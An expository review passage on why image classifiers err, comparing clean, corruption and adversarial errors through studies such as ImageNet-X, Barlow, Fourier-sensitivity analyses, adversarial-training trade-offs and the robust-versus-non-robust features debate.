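Even with perfect labels, we could not tell from a list of wrong answers what made the images difficult. For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) asked trained annotators to describe every ImageNet validation image. The annotators compared each image with three typical ones from the same class and ticked whichever of 16 factors made it different, such as pose, background, lighting, texture or an object blocking the view. The typical images were those a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. The team then used the annotator's written description to pick one main factor per image.

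For each factor, they computed

error ratio = error rate on images with that factor / error rate on all images

A ratio of 2 means the model fails twice as often on those images as it does overall. Across 2,200 models, the ratios were highest for texture, subcategory (an unusual breed or type) and blocked views. Pose and background differed in most images but had little effect on errors. The pattern was much the same for convolutional networks and transformers, and for models trained with or without labels.

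A vision transformer with 84% accuracy misclassified about one in three images affected by the three worst factors, just over twice its overall error rate. But one of these was the main factor in only about 1,000 of the 50,000 images, so together they account for roughly 4% of the model's errors. The figures for blocked views come from only 140 images. Only one annotator described each image, so agreement between annotators can't be measured.

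The labels may be partly responsible here too. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that the original labels were least accurate for the same factors on which the networks did poorly. We would expect this if annotators compared mislabelled images with correctly labelled ones. A fly labelled "bee" looks like an unusual type of bee, so its annotator would tick "subcategory", and the network's answer of "fly" would count as a failure on that factor.

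The team also retrained a ResNet-50 with different alterations to its training images. Blurring the images lowered the error ratios for texture and subcategory, perhaps because the network could no longer depend on fine detail, but raised the ratio for pose. Varying the colours lowered the ratios for colour and brightness and also raised the ratio for pose. The blur result is weak evidence that one change to training can affect both a network's response to a corruption and particular clean errors. It is less clear that either change made the network worse on pose. Each image has one main factor, so the ratios, weighted by the number of images, must average 1. When one ratio falls, another must rise, even if the network makes no more errors of that kind than before.

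### Finding failures without a list of factors

ImageNet-X can only find weaknesses that somebody thought to put on the form. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, describe a method called Barlow that takes its factors from another network. It works in four steps:

1. Run the images of one class through an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and record the values of the features in its last layer before the class scores.
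2. Keep the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the network under study fails.
3. Fit a decision tree of at most three levels to predict failure. Each branch asks whether one feature is above or below some value.
4. Show people the images with the highest values of the chosen feature, with heatmaps of where it responds and copies altered to raise its value further, so that they can give it a name.

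Barlow's last step requires an adversarially trained network. Increasing a feature's activation in such a network changes the image in ways people can recognise, whereas in an ordinary network the changes mostly look like noise.

An ordinary ResNet-50 failed on 31% of the images with the label "purse". Barlow's tree split these images on a feature that responded to buckles. The failure rate was 42% when the feature's value was low and about 21% for the other purses, as calculated from the reported numbers. When the network labelled an image "Rhodesian Ridgeback", a breed of dog, it was wrong 21% of the time overall and 32% of the time when the value of a dog-collar feature was low. Both examples come from the training images, because Barlow needs more than the 50 validation images in each class.

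Singla and colleagues say that these are correlations. Purses without buckles may also be softer, older or more often in someone's hand, and any of those differences could cause the errors. One could test whether the buckle itself matters by removing it from a picture and running the network again. The feature names are reasonably dependable. In a study, all 14 machine-learning practitioners could describe the features for at least one of the two classes they inspected, and ten could do so for both.

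The choice of features limits which causes Barlow can find. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore patterns that a tiny change can reverse, so few of those patterns are likely to be among the features. If an ordinary network misclassifies a clean photograph because of such a pattern, Barlow can only connect the error to a visible trait that tends to accompany the pattern. The method worked better on the errors of the adversarially trained network. In 98% of classes, a single split found a group of images with an error rate at least ten points above the class average and at least a fifth of the class's errors, compared with 60% for the ordinary network. Missing features may explain part of this gap. But adversarially trained networks also tend to make more errors on clean images, which makes it easier to exceed the average by ten points, and the features came from the adversarially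 trained network itself.

### Similar shapes and irrelevant regions on CIFAR-10

Bennett and Min (2020), in *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications*, came closer to testing a specific cause. They trained six convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and counted which classes each one confused. All six confused cats with dogs and cars with trucks, in both directions. Bennett and Min attribute these two-way confusions to similar shapes. They report that one-way confusions, such as ships labelled "plane", varied between networks, and attribute them to interference from irrelevant parts of the picture.

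The evidence for this division is fairly weak. All six networks mistook frogs for cats much more often than cats for frogs, so at least one of the one-way confusions did not vary across networks. A statistical test on the networks' scores also found no difference between the two groups.

For the ships, they took the top 5% of pixels by influence on VGG16's answer, kept those outside the ship, and blacked out small boxes around them. The network then gave the right answer. This is a real intervention, but the paper shows it for only two images and one network. The paper also lacks a control in which boxes of the same size cover other parts of the background. Such a control matters because blank patches can themselves change a network's answer, as Jain and colleagues found.

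### Attributes that are not in the picture

Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019) tried to explain adversarial errors in the same everyday terms in *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*. They used three image datasets, including one of 200 kinds of bird and one of 50 kinds of animal. Each class has a list of attributes, such as "blue head" or "red belly", with a number for how strongly the class shows each one.

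To predict attributes, the team trained a table of weights to convert a ResNet-152's internal features for an image into attribute scores. The predicted class was the one whose attribute list was closest to those scores. To locate the attributes, the team used a separate object detector, Faster R-CNN, which draws boxes around objects and labels them with descriptions such as "brown bird". If a label included a predicted attribute, the team marked that box on the image.

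They then attacked the ResNet-152. With a budget of 0.01, its accuracy fell from 81% to 31% on birds and from 94% to 71% on animals. Before the attack, a picture of a painted bunting scored highly for "blue head" and "red belly". Afterwards, the network labelled it "herring gull", and the attributes changed to "white head" and "white belly". The detector could still locate attributes that the two classes share, but not those that belong only to the wrong class, because nothing in the picture corresponds to them. After adversarial training taught the network to classify attacked pictures correctly, the attributes matched the true class again.

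The changed attributes that Gulshad and colleagues offer as an explanation of the error are closer to a restatement of it. The attribute scores come from the features of the network under attack, so once the attack has moved those features towards "herring gull", the scores are almost certain to change with them. The detector was not a target of the attack, so its failure to find a white head mainly confirms that the bird's head is still blue. It can also detect only 400 attributes, so some may be missing from its output because they are not on that list. The experiment does show that the attack changes the network's internal description of the bird as well as the final label, but it doesn't identify the pattern in the pixels that caused the change.

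### What a visible cause can explain

These studies all used methods for finding causes that people can see or name. An adversarial change of 8/255 leaves nothing new to see, so neither a panel nor a form with 16 factors could have found the cause of the resulting error. The studies therefore don't show that only clean errors have causes that people can understand.

The categories also do not guarantee that the visible cause of a clean error is the real one. Vasudevan and colleagues' panel and Peychev and colleagues' program both judged mistakes mainly by comparing the answer with what the picture shows. If an attacker added a computed pattern to a photograph of a wall clock and the network answered "sundial", both would presumably categorize the error as a confusion between similar classes, even though the pattern caused it. An unmodified photograph of a wall clock could contain a faint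 pattern with the same effect, and the error would go into the same category.

Corruption errors fall between clean and adversarial errors because their causes are only partly visible. A person can see fog in an image but can't tell from it which feature the network lost. None of these teams sorted corruption errors by visible cause, so the share due to each cause can't be compared with the shares for clean errors.

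## Training changes that reduce one kind of error and raise another

Researchers can use retraining to test whether two kinds of error share a cause, even if they can't observe the cause. If one fault produces both, retraining that repairs the fault should reduce both. If retraining reduces only one, they probably have at least partly different causes. Researchers have tested noise augmentation and adversarial training the most. Both methods reduce some corruption errors but increase others, and both usually add clean errors.

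### Gains and losses by corruption

Ford and colleagues found that the noise augmentation that made an Inception v3 network 27 points more accurate on Gaussian noise had mixed effects on other standard ImageNet corruptions, applied in memory. Accuracy rose from 26.4% to 39.4% on frosted-glass blur and from 42.8% to 51.8% on pixelated images, but fell from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% at reduced contrast.

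Adversarial training had similar effects on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose from 59.3% to 82.8% on shot noise and from 51.1% to 80.2% on frosted-glass blur. It rose less on Gaussian and zoom blur, and dropped slightly on defocus and motion blur. It fell from 85.7% to 55.3% under the most severe contrast change and from 76.6% to 44.2% in the most severe fog. With noise augmentation instead, it fell even further under these two corruptions, to 19.4% for contrast and 38.0% for fog.

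The half-space model, which links noise tolerance to the distance of the nearest error, fits the noise results, but the fog and contrast results need a different explanation. Ford and colleagues also tested several published defences that only made gradients useless to the attacker, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. So robustness to noise improved only when the robustness to attacks was real.

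### Spatial frequency

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, proposed one based on spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of striped patterns that differ in width, direction and strength. Broad stripes, which go from light to dark once or twice across the picture, have a low frequency, and stripes a pixel or two wide have a high one. The gradual brightening of a sky is mostly low-frequency, while the texture of fur is mostly high-frequency. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each pattern.

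To map a network's sensitivity to different frequencies, the team scaled striped patterns to a fixed ℓ2 length, added each one separately to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images or subtracted it, and recorded the error rate. An ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise augmentation and adversarial training both made networks much more resistant to high frequencies but slightly less resistant to the lowest. When the team added random noise from a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of either specially trained network.

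Their explanation is that a network trained on noisy images can lower its loss by ignoring fine detail and relying more on broad patterns. Photographs have far more low-frequency content (broad patterns) than high-frequency content (fine detail). Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it drowns out the fine detail but leaves the broad patterns readable. Relying on broad patterns protects the network from noise and also from blur, which mainly removes fine detail. But it makes the network more vulnerable to fog and reduced contrast, which mostly change the broad patterns. Adversarial training has a similar effect because the changes PGD makes to images when attacking an ordinary network also spread over all frequencies.

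Yin and colleagues tested this without noise or attacks by filtering every image before it reached the network. A low-pass filter removes high frequencies, and a high-pass filter removes low ones. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results as percentages of images labelled correctly, averaged over severities.

| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
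| Ordinary | 96.3 | 67.7 | 56.8 | 90.0 | 82.3 | 77.3 |
| Noise augmentation | 93.7 | 92.3 | 80.5 | 71.9 | 57.0 | 82.9 |
| Adversarial training | 87.3 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 72.6 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| Low-pass filter | 92.4 | 74.5 | 87.7 | 81.9 | 69.2 | 83.0 |
| High-pass filter | 93.8 | 53.7 | 47.4 | 88.1 | 78.1 | 67.5 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 78.3 | 76.2 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 86.1 |

The low-pass filter produced the same pattern of gains and losses as noise augmentation, though it helped more with blur and less with noise. On ImageNet, the high-pass filter did the opposite, raising accuracy in fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and at reduced contrast from 44.5% to 49.1%, while lowering accuracy on Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 39.8%. These results are the best evidence for the account because the filters control frequency directly.

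The table also shows how much the apparent benefit of adversarial training depends on the baseline. Corruption lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 19 points on average and the adversarially trained network's by only 6. But the adversarially trained network is 9 points less accurate on clean images, so it is only about 4 points more accurate on corrupted ones. On contrast, it scores 5 points below the ordinary network here but 15 points below in the results of Ford and colleagues, whose ordinary network had the same architecture but scored 92.2%, ten points more than this one.

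### What frequency does not explain

Yin and colleagues report one result that their account does not predict. They generated random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency and trained a network on it. The network became more resistant to low-frequency patterns, as expected, but less accurate on foggy images, in both the mildest and the most severe fog. In the most severe fog, its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary network. The team suggests that a network cannot easily learn to ignore low frequencies because they carry so much of the useful information in photographs.

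The account also leaves contrast unexplained. Reducing an image's contrast moves every colour value the same fraction of the way towards the average, which weakens patterns of all frequencies by the same proportion. The change is mostly low-frequency only because photographs themselves are mostly low-frequency. A network that used only fine detail would lose the same share of its signal as one that used only broad patterns.

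Perhaps networks trained on noise learn to ignore faint patterns, which noise makes unreliable, and then do badly when fog or low contrast makes every pattern faint. This would also explain why training on fog-like noise didn't help with fog. But the low-pass filter lowered accuracy on low-contrast images by 13 points without adding any noise, so frequency probably matters too.

Adversarial errors also involve more than high frequencies. After adversarial training, the changes that PGD finds are mostly low-frequency, like photographs themselves. Even an ordinary network is sensitive to nearly all frequencies, so a defence that removes fine detail, such as JPEG compression, still leaves many frequencies an attacker can use.

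The trade-off between noise and fog isn't inevitable. AutoAugment trains a network on a varied mixture of image edits, which its developers chose to improve clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast edits because those are also test corruptions, and the network still improved on every corruption except pixelation. But variety alone may not be enough. In another experiment, they trained networks on every corruption they could generate except the one being tested. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 90.2% on contrast but only from 90.0% to 90.6% on fog.

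Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measure frequency sensitivity more directly by applying the Fourier transform to a network's input gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each colour value. They found that the frequencies to which a network is most sensitive depend on its training data, training method and architecture. They also shifted this sensitivity by adding a term to the training loss, and accuracy improved on robustness tests. Training can therefore adjust frequency bias, and a frequency profile measured on CIFAR-10 may not hold for another dataset.

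### The claim that the two are independent

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) concluded in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that the two are independent. They trained ResNet-18 networks to sort ImageNet pictures into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish, and repeated the experiments with ResNet-50. They tested ten perturbations. Gaussian noise was the only kind of noise they included, because networks that resisted one kind also resisted the others. They included only one kind of blur for the same reason.

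The robustness score is accuracy on perturbed images divided by accuracy on clean ones. The table compares an ordinary network with one trained on PGD attacks.

| Perturbation | Ordinary | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Interference patterns | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Blocked view | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 |
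| Colour change | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Shifted position | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The mean didn't change, and three other kinds of adversarial training gave means of 0.84 or 0.85. But adversarial training had large effects on several perturbations, and the gains and losses happened to cancel, so this isn't independence in the usual sense.

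The cancellation depends on which perturbations are chosen. If the noise score counted three times and the blur score four times, to match ImageNet-C, the mean would rise from 0.83 to 0.88, and results from the same two networks would suggest that adversarial training helps.

Laugros and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, whether training on perturbations makes a network more robust to adversarial attacks. A network trained on all ten perturbations had a mean score of 0.97 but scored only 0.01 under PGD, compared with 0.00 for the ordinary network. These attacks, with budgets between about 1.3/255 and 12.8/255, were strong enough that they could have hidden a modest improvement, and Ford and colleagues found that noise augmentation made networks moderately more robust to attacks. However, Laugros and colleagues also used weaker attacks, computed on a different network. The ordinary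 network scored between 0.68 and 0.95 under these, and the augmented network scored almost exactly the same, so the evidence for independence is better in this direction.

### Smaller attack budgets

The size of the perturbation budget mattered as much as the choice of corruptions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ordinary adversarial training can greatly lower accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially on fog and contrast. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that earlier studies used published networks without adjusting their budgets, which were suited to defending against attacks.

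Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets from 0.1/255 to 16/255. An ordinary network labelled about 74.6% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 73.8% for a network trained with the usual budget of 8/255 and 82.7% for one trained with 1/255. The next table gives the percentage of images labelled correctly at each method's best setting. ImageNet-100 consists of every tenth ImageNet class.

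| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| Noise on every image | 92.5 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 46.7 |
| Noise on half the images | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 55.2 |

The gains from adversarial training were large on CIFAR-10 but less than one point on ImageNet-100. The team chose each setting by its accuracy on the test corruptions, which could inflate the results. However, choosing with a separate set of corruptions gave the same results.

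Adding noise to every image worked less well than adding it to half of them. Noise of a fixed strength moves every image nearly the same distance from the original, about 2.8 in this CIFAR-10 setting, so a network trained only on noisy images never sees any that are closer. Its loss was lowest near the noise strength used in training and higher for both weaker and stronger noise. Adding noise to only half of the images reduces this problem, and adversarial training avoids it, even though the best ℓ2 budget was only 0.1 and most corruptions move an image more than ten times as far.

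The best ℓ2 budget also depended on the corruption. It was 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise. For fog and contrast, a network trained with even the smallest budget tested, 0.01, did worse than one trained normally.

These findings largely reconcile the two papers. Laugros and colleagues used budgets up to about thirteen times the best budget for CIFAR-10, and their benchmark gave little weight to noise and blur. Kireev and colleagues used a small budget and a benchmark made up mostly of corruptions that adversarial training helps with. Both found that accuracy fell on contrast corruptions. The network that does best on corrupted images is not the one that best resists attacks, because robustness to attacks doesn't extend far beyond the budget used in training.

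### The cost to clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually adds clean errors, and the increase grows with the perturbation budget. Kireev and colleagues found an increase of 1.8 points at a budget of 1/255. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argue that some of this increase may be inherent, and they prove it for a simple artificial task. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give a version with numbers.

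The label y is +1 or −1, with equal probability. One strong feature, x₀, equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 10y/√d and standard deviation 1. If d is 10,000, each weak feature has a mean of only 0.1 in the direction of the label, so it is almost useless alone. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is ten standard deviations from zero. A classifier that uses this average is almost never wrong, while one that uses only x₀ is wrong 10% of the time.

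If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.2, they can shift each weak feature's mean from 0.1 to −0.1, which reverses the sign of the average. They cannot turn x₀ from 1 into −1, so the robust choice is x₀, which has a 10% error rate.

No classifier can avoid this trade-off. Take an example with label +1 and x₀ = 1. The attack makes its weak features look like those of the other class, so it becomes indistinguishable from a clean example with label −1 whose x₀ is wrong. Any classifier that labels one correctly must mislabel the other. A classifier with almost no clean errors must follow the weak features, so the attack fools it on nearly all the examples where x₀ is right.

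In this model, the patterns that prevent clean errors cause adversarial errors, so reducing one kind of error increases the other. But the model assumes that an attack can turn an example of one class into a typical example of the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that images of different classes in real datasets are well separated. They prove that a classifier whose output changes slowly enough near the data could be both accurate and robust on these datasets. They attribute the trade-off to training methods, which either fail to produce such classifiers or don't generalise well enough to new images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, improved generalisation.

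Their proof shows that a good classifier exists, but not that training can find it with the available images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) attributes the trade-off to limited data. It proposes robust self-training, in which an ordinary network labels extra unlabelled images and a second network then trains for robustness on all the images. The paper proves that this removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise, and also tests the method on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of perturbation and adversarial training.

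If limited data is the main reason for the trade-off between clean and adversarial errors, more data could reduce both. The artificial task shows that an inherent trade-off is possible, but it is a poor model of attacks that make small changes to real images, because real images from different classes are well separated.

Newer methods reduce the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training but have not eliminated it. Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, still describe this loss as the usual result. Their method represents each class by one point in the network's internal space and updates these points using only clean images. The rest of the network learns from both clean and attacked images. They report higher clean accuracy than other adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100,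 with competitive robustness to attacks and corruptions.

### Attacks and misleading correlations

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes a more general version of the conflict. A classifier is most accurate on familiar data when it uses every pattern that predicts the label, but to be robust it must ignore patterns that stop working when conditions change. The paper recommends relying on features that cause the label, because these should remain predictive.

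Adversarial training doesn't necessarily favour such features. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, January 2026) studies data with a core feature, which always agrees with the label, and a misleading feature, which usually does. For example, most training photographs of water birds may have water in the background. The researchers trained a linear classifier, used it to make small adversarial changes to the training data, and trained a second classifier on the changed data. They then tested both classifiers on data where the misleading feature didn't help predict the label.

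ℓ∞ attacks made the second classifier better when the misleading feature agreed with the label only moderately often. When the two almost always agreed, the attacks helped if the core feature was easier to learn and hurt if the misleading one was.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the core feature has an average value of 1 in the direction of the label. The misleading feature has a value of 1.5 when it agrees with the label and −1.5 when it doesn't. If it agrees 60% of the time, its average is 0.3. If it agrees 95% of the time, its average is 1.35. An ℓ∞ attack of 0.1 subtracts the same amount from each average:

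| | Before | After | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 1.00 | 0.90 | 10% |
| Misleading feature, agrees 60% of the time | 0.30 | 0.20 | 33% |
| Misleading feature, agrees 95% of the time | 1.35 | 1.25 | 7% |

When agreement is moderate, the attack weakens the misleading feature more than the core feature, so the second classifier relies less on the misleading feature. The attack weakens the core feature more when agreement is nearly constant.

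Wang and colleagues tested their theory only on two-dimensional artificial data, and the change in conditions they studied was a broken correlation, not fog or blur. Their work is still relevant to shared causes because the same training method makes a classifier better or worse under changed conditions depending on the data. A result from one dataset therefore can't settle whether the two kinds of robustness go together.

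### Repairing one corruption at a time

Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, trained a separate network against each of the 15 standard corruptions and tested it on the others. Their method uses class activation maps, which show how strongly each region of an image supports a given class. In an ordinary network, corruption often shifts or breaks up the regions these maps highlight. The team first trained a copy of the network so that its maps for corrupted images matched the original network's maps for the clean versions. They then trained the copy to classify both kinds of image, and alternated between the two steps.

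Testing each network on the 14 corruptions it wasn't repaired for gives 210 combinations. On CIFAR-10, the error rose in only seven of them, six with the network repaired for contrast and one with the network repaired for fog. On ImageNet, the error rose in 72 combinations, though usually only slightly. Most corruption errors on CIFAR-10 therefore seem to have something in common, with contrast again an exception.

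The repairs also reduced the clean error rate on CIFAR-10 from 8.6% to between 6.1% and 7.5%. On ImageNet, it stayed within about half a percentage point of the original 23.9%.

It is less certain that correcting the network's attention caused the improvement. Training on corrupted images without matching the maps reduced the average corruption score only from 94.2 to 82.0, compared with 30.4 for the full method. But that control was surprisingly weak, as it hardly improved results on noise, whereas Yin and colleagues raised accuracy on shot noise from 68% to 92% with noise augmentation. The team also didn't test the repaired networks against adversarial attacks, so the experiment links corruption errors to one another and to clean errors, but not to adversarial ones.

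### Separate routes and new faults

A training method that reduces two kinds of error may fix one shared fault or two separate ones. Combining methods is one way to investigate. If two methods fix the same fault, adding the second to the first should reduce error only slightly further.

Kireev and colleagues report results that allow this comparison. They combined AugMix, which trains on mixtures of randomly edited images, with a form of adversarial training that attacks the network's internal layers as well as its input. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to accuracy on corrupted images, compared with ordinary training.

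| | AugMix | Adversarial training | Both | Sum of separate gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.0 | 9.5 | 13.9 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet-100 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 7.3 | 6.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the two methods seem to fix many of the same errors, although accuracy also had little room to rise, since even clean accuracy was only about 95%. On ImageNet-100, which had more room for improvement, combining the methods gained slightly more than the sum of their separate gains. This suggests that they reduce errors in different ways, but the adversarial gain is small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

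The opposite result, in which one kind of error falls and another rises, is also ambiguous, because training can create faults as well as repair them. In the most severe fog, Ford and colleagues' ordinary network would mislabel about 234 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and their adversarially trained network about 558. At least 324 of those 558 errors must be new. The other 234 could be the original errors, in which case adversarial training fixed none of them. But all 558 could also be new. Adversarial training would then have fixed every original fog error and caused more than twice as many new ones, perhaps by making the network depend on patterns that fog weakens. In that case, the original fog errors could share a cause with adversarial errors even though the fog error rate more than doubled.

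## Experiments on features, labels and internal representations

Researchers can test a suspected cause of errors by adding or removing it and seeing which errors change. This is more direct than counting errors before and after retraining, which doesn't show which fault the retraining fixed. Researchers have run such tests on faint patterns in photographs, wrong labels in training sets and overlapping features inside the network. Most of these experiments compare only clean and adversarial errors, but one also measures corruption errors in the same networks.

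### Learning from mislabelled attacks

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that ordinary photographs contain patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to people. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define two properties:

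- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to agree with the label.
- It is robustly useful if the average is still above zero after an attacker has changed every image, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as low as possible.

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on unmodified images but not under adversarial perturbation. Ordinary training reinforces any feature that predicts the label, without favoring robust ones.

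To test whether adversarial errors involve such features, the team ran this experiment:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Give each training image a target class that has nothing to do with what it shows, and compute a small change that makes the classifier answer with that class.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class. A slightly altered dog may now carry the label "frog".
4. Train a new classifier on these images alone.
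5. Test it on unmodified photographs with their true labels.

Almost all the new training labels look wrong to a person. The team chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule that maps every image in a class to the same other class. The table gives the percentage of clean test images that the new classifiers labelled correctly.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine animal classes |
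|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Attacked, random target | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Attacked, fixed target | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The most informative result is in the last row, where every dog in the training set is labelled "frog". A classifier that learned what dogs look like from this set would call the dogs in the test set frogs, and would score below the 10% that guessing gets on CIFAR-10. This classifier scored 43.7%, so it must have learned "frog" partly from the changes that the attack made to other animals. Those changes help it recognise real frogs only if photographs of frogs contain the same patterns.

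Adversarial errors and correct clean predictions therefore depend partly on the same features. This does not show that adversarial and clean errors share a cause. A real photograph of a dog might contain the frog pattern and be misclassified, but the experiment measures only how many test images the new classifier gets right, not why it gets the others wrong. If anything, the result suggests that reducing adversarial errors conflicts with reducing clean errors, as in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, because a network that gave up these features would lose some clean accuracy.

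A companion experiment removes the features. The team altered unrelated images until they produced internal features in an adversarially trained network that matched those of the training images. A new network trained on the altered images in the ordinary way resisted some attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). With an attack budget of 3/255, their new network labelled 42.2% of images correctly, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary one. With the usual budget of 8/255, it labelled only 2.0% correctly, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. They also repeated the relabelling experiment and got an accuracy of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones.

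### Adversarial errors without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that other adversarial errors involve no such features. He constructed them by changing PGD so that each step pushes one network towards the target class while keeping ten other networks on the true class. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed target, the next class in the list. The table shows the results, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

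| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network under attack | 99.6 | 98.6 |
| Also fools a newly trained network | 52.1 | 0.8 |
| Clean accuracy after training on the relabelled images | 23.7 | 2.5 |
| Answers with the next class instead of the true one | 40.4 | 75.9 |

The new attack works on its target about as well as PGD, but a network trained on its images learns nothing useful from the changes. It relies on the visible object instead and labels dogs as frogs. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial errors come from useful features. They added that the attacks from which networks learned nothing useful were the ones that failed to transfer, which they would expect if transfer depends on features that different networks share.

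The PGD column also shows that the strength of the original result depends on the attack. In that column, the visible object influenced the new network more than the attacker's pattern did (40.4% to 23.7%). With an ℓ2 attack, the pattern had more influence than the object (33.2% to 27.3%).

Nakkiran built these examples on purpose, so they don't show how often an ordinary attack produces similar ones. Crawford and colleagues measured this by training four more copies of a ResNet-50 from different random initializations. They compared the copies' average output on each image before and after a successful attack on the original network. The resulting score is 0 if the output does not change and 1 if it changes as much as it would between typical clean images of the two classes. They call an adversarial error with a score near 0 a bug, because it exploits a quirk of one network.

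They also tested networks trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. In the table, scores below 0.1 count as bugs.

| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary: accuracy under attack | Ordinary: bugs among successful attacks | SAM: accuracy under attack | SAM: bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
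| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

At the perturbation limit most papers use, almost every successful attack changes features that all the copies share, but at the smallest limit most do not. SAM removed many of the bugs but did not make the shared features harder to manipulate. Manipulating them took an average change of 0.013 per colour value with or without SAM, and 0.051 after adversarial training. Adversarial errors therefore have at least two causes, and a change to training can reduce one without affecting the other.

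Bugs are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes to images attacked with Nakkiran's method, 86% went back to their original label, whereas 95% of images from an ordinary attack kept the wrong label. The loss around a bug has a sharp minimum, which suggests that the bug occupies a narrow pocket in image space rather than the broad, flat-edged region that Ford and colleagues found around most of their errors. Random noise would seldom land in such a pocket, so the geometric link between noise errors and adversarial errors should be weaker for bugs than for errors that use shared features.

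### Whether robust and non-robust features can be separated

The relabelling experiment treats robust and non-robust features as two separate sets. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suspected that many non-robust features are small parts of visible ones, such as the whiskers of a cat, rather than quirks of the dataset unrelated to cats.

They trained classifiers on relabelled adversarial images, as Ilyas and colleagues had, so that only non-robust features were useful. They then tested these classifiers on images built to contain only the features of an adversarially trained network. If the two sets of features were unrelated, the classifiers should do no better than chance. When the attacks' target classes were chosen at random, the classifiers scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 24% to 31% on nine ImageNet classes,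 where chance is 11%.

The version with fixed targets is a stricter test, because any visible features the classifier learned would push it towards the wrong class and its accuracy below guessing. The classifier scored 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22% to 24% on ImageNet. The margin over guessing is small on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

The result depends on the test images containing no independent non-robust patterns, which is hard to guarantee. Crawford and colleagues found that networks trained on images built this way had gone back to using non-robust features. The construction may leave faint traces of these features, or robust features may be made of non-robust ones, as Springer and colleagues argue. Either way, nobody has produced a dataset with one kind of feature and none of the other.

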